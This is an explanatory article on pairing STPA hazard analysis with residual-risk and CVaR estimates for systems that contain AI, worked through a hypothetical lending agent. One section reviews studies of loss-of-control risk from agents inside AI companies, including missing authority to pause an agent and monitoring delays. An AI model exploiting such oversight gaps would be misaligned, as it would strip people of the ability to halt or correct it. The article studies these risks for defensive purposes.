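# Combining hazard analysis with tail-risk measures for the safety of systems that contain AI

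## Hazards, failure paths and residual risk

Safety engineers can assess a system that contains AI with structural hazard analysis, which traces how harm comes about, and tail-risk measures, which quantify the worst outcomes. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains one form of structural hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for working engineers. The analyst draws the system as parts that send each other commands and feedback, then looks for exchanges that could lead to harm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a tail-risk measure from finance, is the average loss over, say, the worst 1% of cases. STPA identifies ways the system could do harm but doesn't measure the risk that remains after repairs, while an analyst can calculate CVaR without knowing how the losses would come about.

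The split matters more now that companies hand work to AI agents. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into steps, carries them out over many rounds of decisions, and changes things outside itself, such as records, workflows and machines, with little or no human approval of each step. An early mistake can affect many later steps before anyone notices it.

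### A loan agent

A hypothetical lender uses an AI agent to process loan applications. The agent reads an applicant's uploaded documents, extracts facts such as income, and sends them to a policy checker, an ordinary program that applies the lender's rules and returns a pass or a fail. The agent also writes to the customer and can release the funds. The checker flags every loan above $30,000 for human review. All figures about this lender are illustrative.

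The case adapts a banking agent from Karim and colleagues. In their version, a corrupted record enters the data and influences the agent's decision, and review is delayed. The resulting harm is a misused workflow and a broken audit trail. The case here lets the agent make payments, which makes the harm easier to count.

| Term | Meaning | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The whole chain of model calls, tool calls and human decisions from request to final effect | Everything from the upload of documents to the money's arrival in an account |
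| Loss | An outcome the people responsible will not accept | $40,000 goes to a fraudster and does not come back |
| Hazard | A system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment | The agent can release funds on a flagged application while the review is still open |
| Failure path | The ordered steps by which a first disturbance passes through a system and ends in a loss | A forged payslip yields a false income, the checker passes it, the agent pays, the review comes too late |
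| Safeguard | Any measure that makes a loss less likely or less severe | A lock on payment until the reviewer has decided |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place | What the lender still stands to lose with the lock fitted |

A hazard is a state, and it can last for months without hurting anyone. If every applicant is honest, the worst result of the lender's hazard is that some people are paid a day early. The loss occurs only when the hazard is combined with a forger. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, likewise defines a hazardous state, such as a runaway reaction in a chemical plant, as one in which a loss can occur under some conditions. Focusing on the state is useful to engineers because they can change it. The lender cannot eliminate forgers, but it can redesign the workflow so that the agent can never pay while a review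 is open. VTT, the Finnish research centre, includes this idea in its definition of a hazard as a state that the system's designers can eliminate or manage.

Other authors use "hazard" more loosely. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) define it in the glossary of *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* as a condition that could lead to harm, but in the main text they describe it as an event that people in other contexts may call a fault, a defect or an error. One of their examples is a car's failure to detect a pedestrian. In the stricter usage, that missed detection is a step on a failure path, and it helps to cause the hazard, which is a car moving towards a person without braking. A team that confuses the two will list the AI model's errors as hazards.

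A failure path is a sequence. Karim and colleagues write it as

π = [(ℓ₁, m₁), (ℓ₂, m₂), …, (ℓₙ, mₙ)],

where each ℓ is a layer of the system (data, say, or computation, or timing) and each m is the way in which that layer goes wrong, such as corruption or delay. Each step must be able to cause the next one in the system as somebody actually built it. Their banking path runs from corrupted data to corrupted computation to a delay in timing, and from there into the outside workflow. The word "failure" here does not imply a broken part; a delay can be a perfectly ordinary queue. One hazard may also lie on many paths. The lender's open payment authority would serve a forger, and it would serve equally well an honest applicant who typed an extra zero.

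The people responsible decide what counts as a loss. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. That would leave out a leaked bank statement. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on the theory behind STPA, also includes damage to reputation and legal trouble, whether accidental or intentional. This wider definition suits a lender better because it covers deliberate acts such as forgery.

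### When every part works

Suppose four specifications govern the workflow. The agent must copy figures from documents accurately. The checker must apply the rules to the figures it receives and flag large loans. The payment tool must pay within two hours of a pass, because the lender advertises fast decisions. The reviewer must decide each flagged case within one working day.

On Tuesday at 15:00, an applicant uploads a well-forged payslip and asks for $40,000. The agent copies the printed income accurately. At 15:05, the checker passes the application, which is correct for those figures, and flags it for review. The payment tool sends the money at 16:30. On Wednesday at 10:00, the reviewer opens the file, spots the forgery and refuses the loan, correctly and on time, but seventeen and a half hours after the money was sent.

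A tester who tests these four parts separately will pass them all. Nobody wrote down the rule that payment must come after review, because it belongs to no single part.

Leveson and Thomas explain why such tests mislead. Engineers have long handled complexity by splitting a system into components, studying each one alone and combining the results. This works if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole system, have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and interact in ways that can be examined in pairs. The lender's reviewer does not meet the second condition. The reviewer stops every forgery when tested alone with a stack of files and no time limit, but stops none in the workflow, despite having the same skill, because the payment has already gone out.

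Their handbook describes similar real cases. Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs made the sensors give false signals. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. A case with smaller losses involved the ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars.

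In a more recent paper, Leveson applies this point to software. Software does not wear out, but it leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system.

Testing how well a language model reads documents is worthwhile because, unlike the lander's software, the model does make plain mistakes. Leveson would agree, since she keeps component failure among the causes of accidents and adds others. But better reading would not have prevented Tuesday's loss, because the agent read the payslip correctly. The lender had left out the requirement that the payment tool wait for the reviewer. Component tests are enough once somebody has found that requirement, but finding it means examining payment and review together, including their timing.

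### Two questions, and what the second is for

Anyone who has to decide whether a system is safe enough needs to know two things: by what mechanism does harm arise, and how much risk remains? An old definition of risk already has room for both. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, take it from Kaplan and Garrick's work of 1981, which treats risk as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n.

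In each triplet, sᵢ is an accident scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. Answering the question about mechanism gives sᵢ, and answering the question about quantity gives fᵢ and cᵢ with the effect of safeguards included.

ISO/IEC's guide gives the clearest definition of residual risk, which is the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025, so this wording is current. The guide also states that every product and system includes hazards and therefore carries some residual risk. In the guide, safety means that risk has been reduced to a level that people accept in the given context.

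A residual risk figure depends on whose safeguards it includes. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. If the lender bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor's figure cannot include a payment lock that the lender has not installed yet.

The timing of a residual risk calculation also matters. The US military removed the term "residual mishap risk" from its system safety standard in 2012. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that policy since 2007 had required officials to accept a risk before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, while the old concept called for acceptance at only one point. The concept also encouraged teams to "close" a hazard and stop looking for improvements. The Department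 of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* replaces it with three quantities, each tied to a point in time: initial risk, the risk of a particular configuration during a particular event, and the target that the programme plans to reach. This is a good argument against treating a residual risk figure as lasting proof of safety. It applies with some force to an AI agent, because its owner may replace the underlying model overnight. But it doesn't undermine the idea that some risk remains after safeguards are applied.

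A risk figure is used first to decide whether to accept a system. Under the military standard, a team assigns each risk a severity category and a probability level, then uses a matrix to combine them into a grade from Low to High. The grade determines who may accept the risk. In Rodriguez's version of the matrix, a loss of more than $10 million with "remote" probability is Serious and requires acceptance by a programme executive office. A loss between $1 million and $10 million at the same probability is Medium, and the programme manager may accept it alone.

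Grades are too coarse for the second use, choosing between safeguards. A design that could lose $1.1 million and one that could lose $9.9 million, both with remote probability, fall in the same cell, so the lender needs to estimate the loss in dollars. Suppose forgers would take $40,000 three times a year from the current workflow, or $120,000 in all. A forgery detector that catches two of the three would reduce the loss to $40,000 a year. Locking payment until the review is over would reduce it to $12,000, if staff override the lock for one forged case in ten and reviewers catch every forgery they review before payment. The lock is therefore the better choice, unless it does harm of its own. ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk can create another, and a payment that arrives a day late may cause an honest applicant to lose a house.

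The third use is deciding how to spend a limited safety budget. AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a summary of the military process, has teams estimate the expected risk reduction of each alternative and then reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The estimates have to cover the whole workflow, because the value of each safeguard depends on the others. The lender's detector saves $80,000 a year on its own. If it is added behind the lock and the two fail independently, it cuts the annual loss from $12,000 to $4,000, a saving of $8,000. A detector that costs $20,000 a year is therefore worth buying only if the lock is not already in place.

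These sums are all averages, so they can hide the risk of a rare, very large loss. A residual risk of $12,000 a year could mean a $40,000 theft about every three years, or it could mean a $1.2 million loss once in a century, which might close a small lender. Tail measures such as CVaR distinguish these two cases.

### The claimed gap

Karim and colleagues, writing in July 2026, claim that structural methods such as STPA identify causal pathways but "stop before a transferable residual-risk estimate", while quantitative methods such as CVaR produce estimates but usually "treat the system between threat and loss as a black box". To their knowledge, nobody had combined the two kinds of method in a single framework, so they propose one that scores each failure path.

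Flehmig and colleagues reviewed methods for evaluating the risk of AI-enabled systems and found that even the literature recommending a system-theoretic approach uses STPA only to identify risks, not to evaluate them. Leveson would be unlikely to call this an oversight, because her theory defines risk by how well a system enforces its safety constraints and leaves out probability.

Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because engineers have for decades had methods that give both a path to a loss and a number for its probability. Leveson and Thomas describe how an analyst lays out a chain of events that ends in a loss, as in a fault tree or an event tree, and combines the probabilities of the events into one for the chain. They object that the arithmetic needs events that follow a probability distribution, and that software and human behaviour do not. This objection applies less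 clearly to language models, because their outputs vary and a tester can count how often they misread a payslip, although a rate measured on last year's documents may not hold once a forger adapts. On Tuesday, in any case, there was no misreading to count. If the gap is real, it lies in workflows like the lender's, where a loss can occur even when every part meets its specification, so a table of component failure rates would not include it.

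## How STPA finds hazards in a system that contains AI

### The accident model behind STPA

Failure rates can't explain Tuesday's loss, because nothing at the lender failed. STPA can deal with such a case because it is based on a different model of why accidents happen, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In STAMP, a system is safe while its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and losses come from inadequate control of that behaviour. Control can be inadequate because of a broken valve, a bad requirement, a confused operator, or two machines that both work as designed but interfere with each other.

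The basic unit of the model is a feedback loop. A *controller* is a person, an organisation or a program that makes decisions about a process and sends it control actions. *Feedback* is the information that comes back from the process, and the controller uses it to update its *process model*, which is its picture of the process's current state. For a pilot this is a mental picture, and for a program it may be a few variables.

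A controller with a wrong process model can cause an accident even when it follows its rules. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented the pilots from using the thrust reversers in the air. The software detected landings partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. On a very wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, so the software still treated the plane as airborne and blocked the reversers. The plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

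In the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, the human operators had the wrong process model. Leveson describes how they were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which they and the designers believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once established this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system, working as designed, closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising and thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

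### The four steps at the lender

STPA uses this model to look for accidents before they happen. The lender's analyst begins with the losses. Suppose there are three: the lender loses money (L1), a customer's private data reaches an outsider (L2), or an honest applicant suffers because a loan comes late or not at all (L3). The analyst then lists the hazards and links each one to the losses it could cause:

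- H1: Funds can leave the lender while a required review is open (L1).
- H2: The lender's records contain false facts about an applicant (L1, L3).
- H3: Someone with no right to a customer's file can read it (L2).
- H4: An approved applicant still has no money on the day it is due (L3).

The list leaves out "the agent misreads a payslip" because that is a possible cause rather than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who starts with causes will easily overlook others. Every hazard must also be a state that the lender never wants. "The agent can release funds" could contribute to a loss, but it is not a hazard because the lender bought the agent to release funds.

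For most systems, the analyst needs to list no more than seven to ten hazards. The analyst inverts each one to get a constraint, such as "no funds may leave the lender while a required review is open". The analyst leaves a payment lock out of the constraint because there may be a better way to keep the funds from leaving.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The controllers with the most authority go at the top, control actions point down and feedback points up. The table below lists the lender's main control loops. It includes one party not mentioned so far, an outside firm that verifies incomes and needs temporary access to some applicants' files.

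| Controller | Control action | Recipient | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Approve or refuse a flagged loan | Agent | The application and its documents |
| Agent | Enter an applicant's income | Customer records | The stored entry |
| Agent | Send a file to a customer | Mail tool | Delivery notice |
| Agent | Give the verifier access to a file | File-sharing tool | List of people with access |
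| Agent | Release funds | Payment tool | Confirmation of payment |

The policy checker also sends the agent a pass or a fail, and a flag if the loan is large. Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. Here the agent decides when to pay but gets no feedback about whether a review is still open. The diagram shows only which commands and information the parts can exchange. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that commands will be followed or that feedback will be accurate.

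The third step is to take each control action and look for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example at the lender | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent enters an income in the customer records when the payslip is forged | H2 |
| Withheld | The agent does not release funds for an approved loan on the day the applicant's house purchase completes | H4 |
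| Mistimed | The agent releases funds while a required review is open | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps the verifier's access open after the income check has ended | H3 |

The last type applies only to control actions that have a duration, such as access to a file, which lasts until someone ends it. It does not apply to releasing funds, which happens at a single moment.

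Every unsafe control action on the list has to include a context, because an action that was always unsafe would not be in the design. The context describes the actual conditions, whatever the controller believes. "The agent pays because it wrongly treats the review as finished" includes a cause, which belongs in the next step. Leveson and Thomas also keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard against it exists, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard doesn't work.

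In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios that explain how an unsafe control action could occur. For the early payment, one scenario is that the agent receives no information about the review, so its process model contains only the pass, and its instructions are to pay within two hours of a pass. The analyst also looks for cases in which a controller gives the right command but the command has no effect. For example, the reviewer may refuse a loan within the hour and the agent may cancel the payment at once, but the payment tool has already put the transfer in a batch that it cannot recall.

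A loss scenario gives the causes. To follow the harm from beginning to end, the analyst arranges the events in order, as failure paths. The lender has three that matter most (the amounts are illustrative):

| Failure path | Steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| False record | A forged payslip puts a false income in the customer records → the checker passes the application → the lender approves it | $25,000 goes to a fraudster |
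| Wrong recipient | Two customers have the same name → the agent selects the wrong address → the mail tool sends the file | A stranger receives a customer's bank statements |
| Late review | The checker passes a large loan and flags it → the agent releases the funds → the reviewer refuses the loan the next morning | $40,000 goes to a fraudster |

Tuesday's loss followed the late-review path, although it also began with a forged payslip. On the false-record path, the loan is below $30,000, so no reviewer sees it. A payment lock would therefore block the late-review path and have no effect on the other two.

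### What changes when a controller is an AI model

The agent fits into this diagram like any other controller, but it is harder to analyse than a brake system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) is an early attempt to find out what STPA needs when the system includes machine learning. The team applied STPA to three systems: a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image models, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen. The team drew nine control diagrams and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

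They found that all four steps carry over. The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change, and the first step needed the most. The losses for the storyboard system included loss of creativity and diversity, which don't appear in a typical analysis of an aircraft. They also found hazards that an audit of the model alone would miss. Even if the sepsis model performed acceptably in such an audit, a doctor who trusted it too much or misread its alarms could misdiagnose a baby.

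One difficulty is that nobody can inspect the process model of a large neural network. An engineer can read the applicant's income from a variable in the lender's policy checker, but the agent's language model has no equivalent variable that shows whether it treats a review as finished. The engineer could ask the agent, but its answer is another output that may be wrong.

The people Rismani and colleagues consulted also said they had little insight into what their models had learned. The researchers therefore drew the system boundaries around the work of building and using a model, where people make decisions they can change. The lender's analyst can do something similar by changing what feedback the agent receives, or by having the payment tool check the review status directly.

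Capability is also uncertain, and it changes. A vendor may update the model, or staff may start using the agent for loans to small businesses when nobody has tested it on company accounts. Rismani and colleagues treat such loss scenarios as unique to AI, arguing that traditional STPA deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. This seems overstated, because the catalyst at Moerdijk also changed after tests had shown it to be safe, and Leveson wants companies to monitor the assumptions behind a design for this reason. AI differs more in how often it changes and how much warning users get, since a lender that rents its model may learn of a change only after the vendor has made it.

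The third step is harder when outputs are open-ended. A brake command has an amount and a direction, so the analyst can ask what happens if either is wrong, but an email from the agent can be wrong in more ways than anyone could list. It might promise a loan that nobody has approved or mention another applicant's income.

Rismani and colleagues had the same problem with the image models. They couldn't tell whether anyone could prevent a given hazard within a boundary as vague as "use of the demo", so they narrowed it to the creation and publication of a particular storyboard. For the lender, "communicate with customers" is also too vague to analyze, but an analyst could use "send an applicant the decision on their own loan".

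PHASE also allows for parts that change roles. The sepsis model is supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its alarms, the model becomes the controller. The same can happen at the lender without any such rule, if the reviewer has two hundred files to get through in a day and simply accepts the agent's recommendations. The reviewer will still be at the top of the diagram, but the agent will be making the decisions.

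These are good reasons to adapt STPA, though the study is weaker evidence that the adapted version prevents losses. The lead author did the analyses, and her co-authors and subject experts checked them. None of the three systems was an agent like the lender's.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer analysts more specific help. They considered how an advanced AI system could cause trouble at each part of a simple feedback loop, and produced a table of prompts for the fourth step. Their causes of bad decisions by a human controller include the AI system's greater speed and knowledge, and the owner's dependence on it. The prompt about speed would have helped the lender, whose agent paid within 85 minutes of the pass, while the reviewer had a full working day.

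Their table covers only one arrangement, in which people supervise a process that contains AI. The reviewer's loop with the agent fits this arrangement. They leave out AI systems that act as controllers, as the lender's agent does when it commands the payment tool. They also leave out people who try to subvert the system, such as forgers.

### Agents inside AI companies

Two other studies look at agents that AI companies use internally. Like the lender's agent, these agents can take actions with serious consequences, and people and software monitor them.

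In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) started from a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a research agent with access to a company's valuable code. Mylius identified fourteen entities in and around the system, six losses, and eighteen hazards, then traced one hazard through four unsafe control actions to their causes.

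Some of the causes he found were technical, such as a software bug in a routine operation whose result nobody checked. Others were organizational. In one scenario, staff notice a serious incident but put off shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish a project, and the security team doesn't have the authority to overrule them. Evaluating the model would not reveal this problem, because the problem would exist whatever model the company used.

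Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. This conclusion is reasonable but modest. The safety case he compared it with was a sketch that its authors never meant to be exhaustive, and he acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He recommends that AI companies try STPA on one threat, with one or two people, and record how many new loss scenarios they find and how much effort the work takes.

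Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small tasks and records how each result follows from the last. But he cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who concluded that using language models to produce safety arguments should count as experimental until further research shows it to be valid. A model that drafts a list of unsafe control actions can also leave one out, and a missing entry is much harder for a reviewer to spot than a wrong one.

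Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent at an imaginary AI company. They based the company on regulations, recent research and real developers' public documents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring and human code review, and asked what could still go wrong.

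Two of their three methods were STPA and STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which applies similar ideas to a written plan for a system. With STECA they found about fifty places where the published plans were incomplete or inconsistent. The plans named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the agent, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. One role could approve a temporary expansion of the agent's use before an audit, but no role had the matching power to reduce it. The lender should likewise ask who can take away its agent's access to the payment tool if the agent starts making bad payments on a Saturday.

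Carlucci and colleagues also report that delays in monitoring and intervention can make a valid control action ineffective, as happened to the reviewer's refusal at the lender. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study ordinary variation in how people work, and found that it can slowly weaken safeguards without any single failure.

The study relied on public documents, so the missing roles may exist inside real companies. Its results also aren't fully independent support for those of Barrett and colleagues, because Sean Fillingham co-wrote both studies. The results do show that the method finds specific gaps that a company could confirm or rule out from its own records.

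### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Enthusiasts for STPA make the stronger claim that it finds hazards other systematic methods miss. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that evaluations had compared it with fault trees, event trees, FMECA (failure modes and effects criticality analysis) and HAZOP (hazard and operability study). They said that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios the older method found and many more, for much less time and money. They gave no figures and referred readers to presentations at MIT workshops.

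There is good theoretical reason to expect STPA to have some advantage over fault trees and FMECA. An analyst who builds a fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. In FMECA, the analyst asks how each component could fail. Neither method directs attention to the lender's payment tool, because the tool did what its specification required.

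HAZOP comes closer, because the analyst looks for any deviation from the intended design, not only breakdowns. But the lender's design called for payment within two hours of a pass, so a payment after 85 minutes was not a deviation. A clever analyst could still have noticed the problem with any of these methods, but STPA requires the analyst to consider a mistimed payment routinely.

The best evidence comes from a comparison of HAZOP and STPA by Jamal and colleagues (2022), which Leveson describes in her 2026 article. They compared the two methods on a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. A qualified HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design lacked a requirement to cut off a seal gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, shut down. The HAZOP team had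 not identified this requirement.

A separate team that did not know about the fire then applied STPA, using only information from before the plant started operating. The team identified the fire's causes and the corrective actions that the plant had since taken, with less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and in less than half the time. Both teams had experts with more than a decade of experience in their method, and the HAZOP team knew the plant better.

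This is a much better test than most, but it has an important limitation. The researchers already knew that HAZOP had missed the cause of this fire, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that question. The test covered only one plant, and a fair comparison would also need plants where STPA had been used first and something had later gone wrong. Leveson does not report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is hard to say how many an engineer would have had to read to find the one that mattered.

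Leveson's own claims here are more cautious than the handbook's. She writes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, and that the published comparisons often involve very simple systems or STPA teams with little experience. She thinks researchers still need to compare the costs of the two methods.

Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA can be worth the effort on complex software, but the pilot did not compare it with another method, and one of the pilot's two authors was Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook.

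This evidence gives the lender good reason to use STPA. The lender may still need a fault tree, particularly for equipment that can break.

### The analyst and the diagram

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete". Even if they are, an STPA can miss hazards, because the types cover the ways in which a given control action can be unsafe but don't ensure that the analyst has included every control action. If the lender's analyst forgets that the agent can send email, her analysis will miss the wrong-recipient path, however carefully she fills in the rest of the table.

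The method does catch some mistakes. If an unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard is probably missing from the list. If the analyst mislabels a control action as feedback, she should still find the same problem in the fourth step, when she considers what happens if feedback is late or absent. But this works only if she included the control action in her diagram.

People who apply STPA to AI mostly concede the point. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that is guaranteed to find every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would produce different control structures and different hazards. They regard this as normal for a qualitative method, whose purpose is to let others examine the analyst's judgements. This is a fair defence against the charge that STPA is arbitrary, but it doesn't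 help much with omissions, because people examining a diagram tend to look at what is on it.

Rismani and colleagues propose that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, do the analysis separately and compare their lists. This would help, and it would also show how much the results depend on the analyst. If two teams at the lender found nearly the same failure paths, the lender could have more confidence in both lists. If each team found several paths that the other had missed, the lender could reasonably suspect that both had missed more.

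An AI agent can act only through the tools it has permission to use, so a programmer can also check the diagram against a list of those permissions. The list would include the email tool even if the analyst had forgotten it. This check is much less useful when the agent's powers are broad. If the lender gives the agent a web browser, for example, one entry on the list covers everything a person can do on a website.

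## Why STPA gives no figure for residual risk

Leveson deliberately left a figure for residual risk out of STPA, so even a complete list of the lender's failure paths would not include one. In her 2026 article, she defines risk in STAMP by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints on system behavior", rather than by the probability and severity of failures. She uses "controls" broadly, for safeguards ranging from relief valves to government inspections.

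An analyst could still attach a probability to each path after finishing the four steps. Leveson thinks the result would usually mislead people, and her reasons apply to any method that adds a probability to a hazard analysis.

### The argument against likelihood

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson criticises the kind of risk matrix the US military uses. She has few complaints about severity, but says that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy".

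One reason is that a new system has no history of its own. Engineers usually build a new system because existing ones are no longer good enough, so it differs from them, often by relying more on software. The lender has years of fraud records, but they date from when clerks read the payslips.

Software makes this worse because it usually causes accidents through flawed requirements, as at the lender, and the usual remedies don't fix those. Redundancy protects against parts that wear out, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistake as the first. Rigorous development helps programmers meet the requirements but has no effect on whether the requirements are right.

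Analysts have failure rates for standard components, so they tend to count component failures and leave out everything else. Leveson compares them to the drunk who looks for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there. According to Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica (2023), in *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation*, STPA produces no probability because computing one would require analysts to exclude causes that are not random or have no data. Analysts also tend to assess failures one at a time. A helicopter crew may cope with losing either its altitude reading or its heading, but lose control if both fail in bad visibility.

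Finally, systems drift towards higher risk even if their design stays the same, because people find new uses for them and their surroundings change. The lender's staff might override the payment lock once for an urgent house purchase and be doing it every week a year later. A risk estimate from the first month would then be far too low.

Experts can't easily fill these gaps with their own judgement. Leveson cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that found many biases in how people estimate risk. For example, people often treat an event as unlikely because they have trouble imagining how it could happen.

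### How well have the estimates done?

Leveson says researchers have tested probabilistic risk analysis only a few times, with poor results each time. She knows of no scientific test of the risk matrix. Her own evidence, which she calls "anecdotal", comes from two defence projects in which her group applied STPA and compared the results with the official risk assessments.

The first project was an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable because of redundant hardware and rigorous software development. It rated the loss of external communications as relatively unlikely. The STPA team found realistic ways for each of these failures to occur. Leveson notes that lost communication between a Black Hawk crew, fighter pilots and air controllers had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994.

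The second was a naval vessel with a software-intensive positioning system. The vessel went into operation on the basis of the official assessment, and nobody acted on the STPA. Within two months it hit a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the scenario "sounds like" one the STPA team had identified.

The submarine case is more impressive because the analysis came before the accident, whereas the Black Hawk team already knew about the events of 1994 when it began work. But Leveson doesn't report how many other scenarios the submarine team listed, and her own group judged how well the analysis matched the accident. Both cases also show only that particular assessments left things out, not that nobody can estimate likelihood.

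*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, gives the example of the Boeing 787's batteries. Boeing predicted one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries caught fire within the first 52,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Two fires were enough to show that Boeing's estimate was almost certainly wrong, because Boeing had committed to a number. A rating of "well protected" is much harder to prove wrong, which is an argument for making numerical estimates.

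### Rating the safeguards instead

Leveson proposes changing the matrix so that analysts grade hazards instead of component failures, and replace likelihood with the strength of the safeguards available against each cause. She suggests four levels of strength. The strongest safeguards eliminate the cause through design, the second make it less frequent through design, the third detect it and limit the harm, and the weakest consist only of training and procedures.

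Gregorian and Yoo turn these levels into scores. A design change that makes the cause rarer scores 3 points, detection with a response scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. The analyst adds up the points but counts each level only once, so two design changes still score 3. The total runs from 0 to 6, with a separate category for causes the designers have eliminated. To satisfy the military standard, they match each total to one of its probability categories: 0 is Frequent, 1 is Probable, 2 or 3 is Occasional, 4 or 5 is Remote, and 6 is Improbable.

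Severity has four categories, from 1 (Catastrophic) to 4 (Negligible). The analyst estimates how severe the loss would be with each safeguard alone, averages the results and rounds down, towards the worse category.

Consider the lender's late-review path, where the agent pays a forger before the reviewer refuses the loan. The military's categories are too large for a small lender, so suppose it counts a loss above $25,000 as Critical (2) and one between $1,000 and $25,000 as Marginal (3). It is considering three safeguards:

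- The payment lock is a design change. Staff override it for one forged case in ten, and the whole $40,000 is then lost, so the severity remains Critical.
- An alarm tells staff when money has left on a file that is still under review. They recover half of it, which reduces the loss to $20,000, or Marginal.
- A rule requires a manager's signature for each override. It halves the number of overrides but doesn't reduce the loss when one occurs.

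The table shows the grades from the military matrix beside the expected losses, again for three forged applications a year. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Safeguards | Score | Probability category | Severity | Grade | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Frequent | Critical | High | $120,000 |
| Alarm | 2 | Occasional | Marginal | Medium | $60,000 |
| Lock | 3 | Occasional | Critical | Serious | $12,000 |
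| Lock and alarm | 5 | Remote | Critical | Medium | $6,000 |
| Lock, alarm and rule | 6 | Improbable | Critical | Medium | $3,000 |

The lock gets a worse grade than the alarm, although the alarm leaves the lender with five times the expected loss. This happens because the alarm brings each loss just below the $25,000 cutoff. If the lender had set the cutoff at $15,000, both safeguards would be graded Serious. Leveson lists this kind of arbitrariness among the faults of ordinary risk matrices, and the new version has it too.

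The scores also don't reflect how well a safeguard works. If staff overrode the lock for half of the forged payments, the expected loss would be $60,000 a year, but the lock would still get 3 points. Leveson acknowledges that her ranking may be too simple, and suggests also estimating how thoroughly each safeguard deals with its cause. For the lock, the natural estimate is the share of forged payments it stops, which is a probability.

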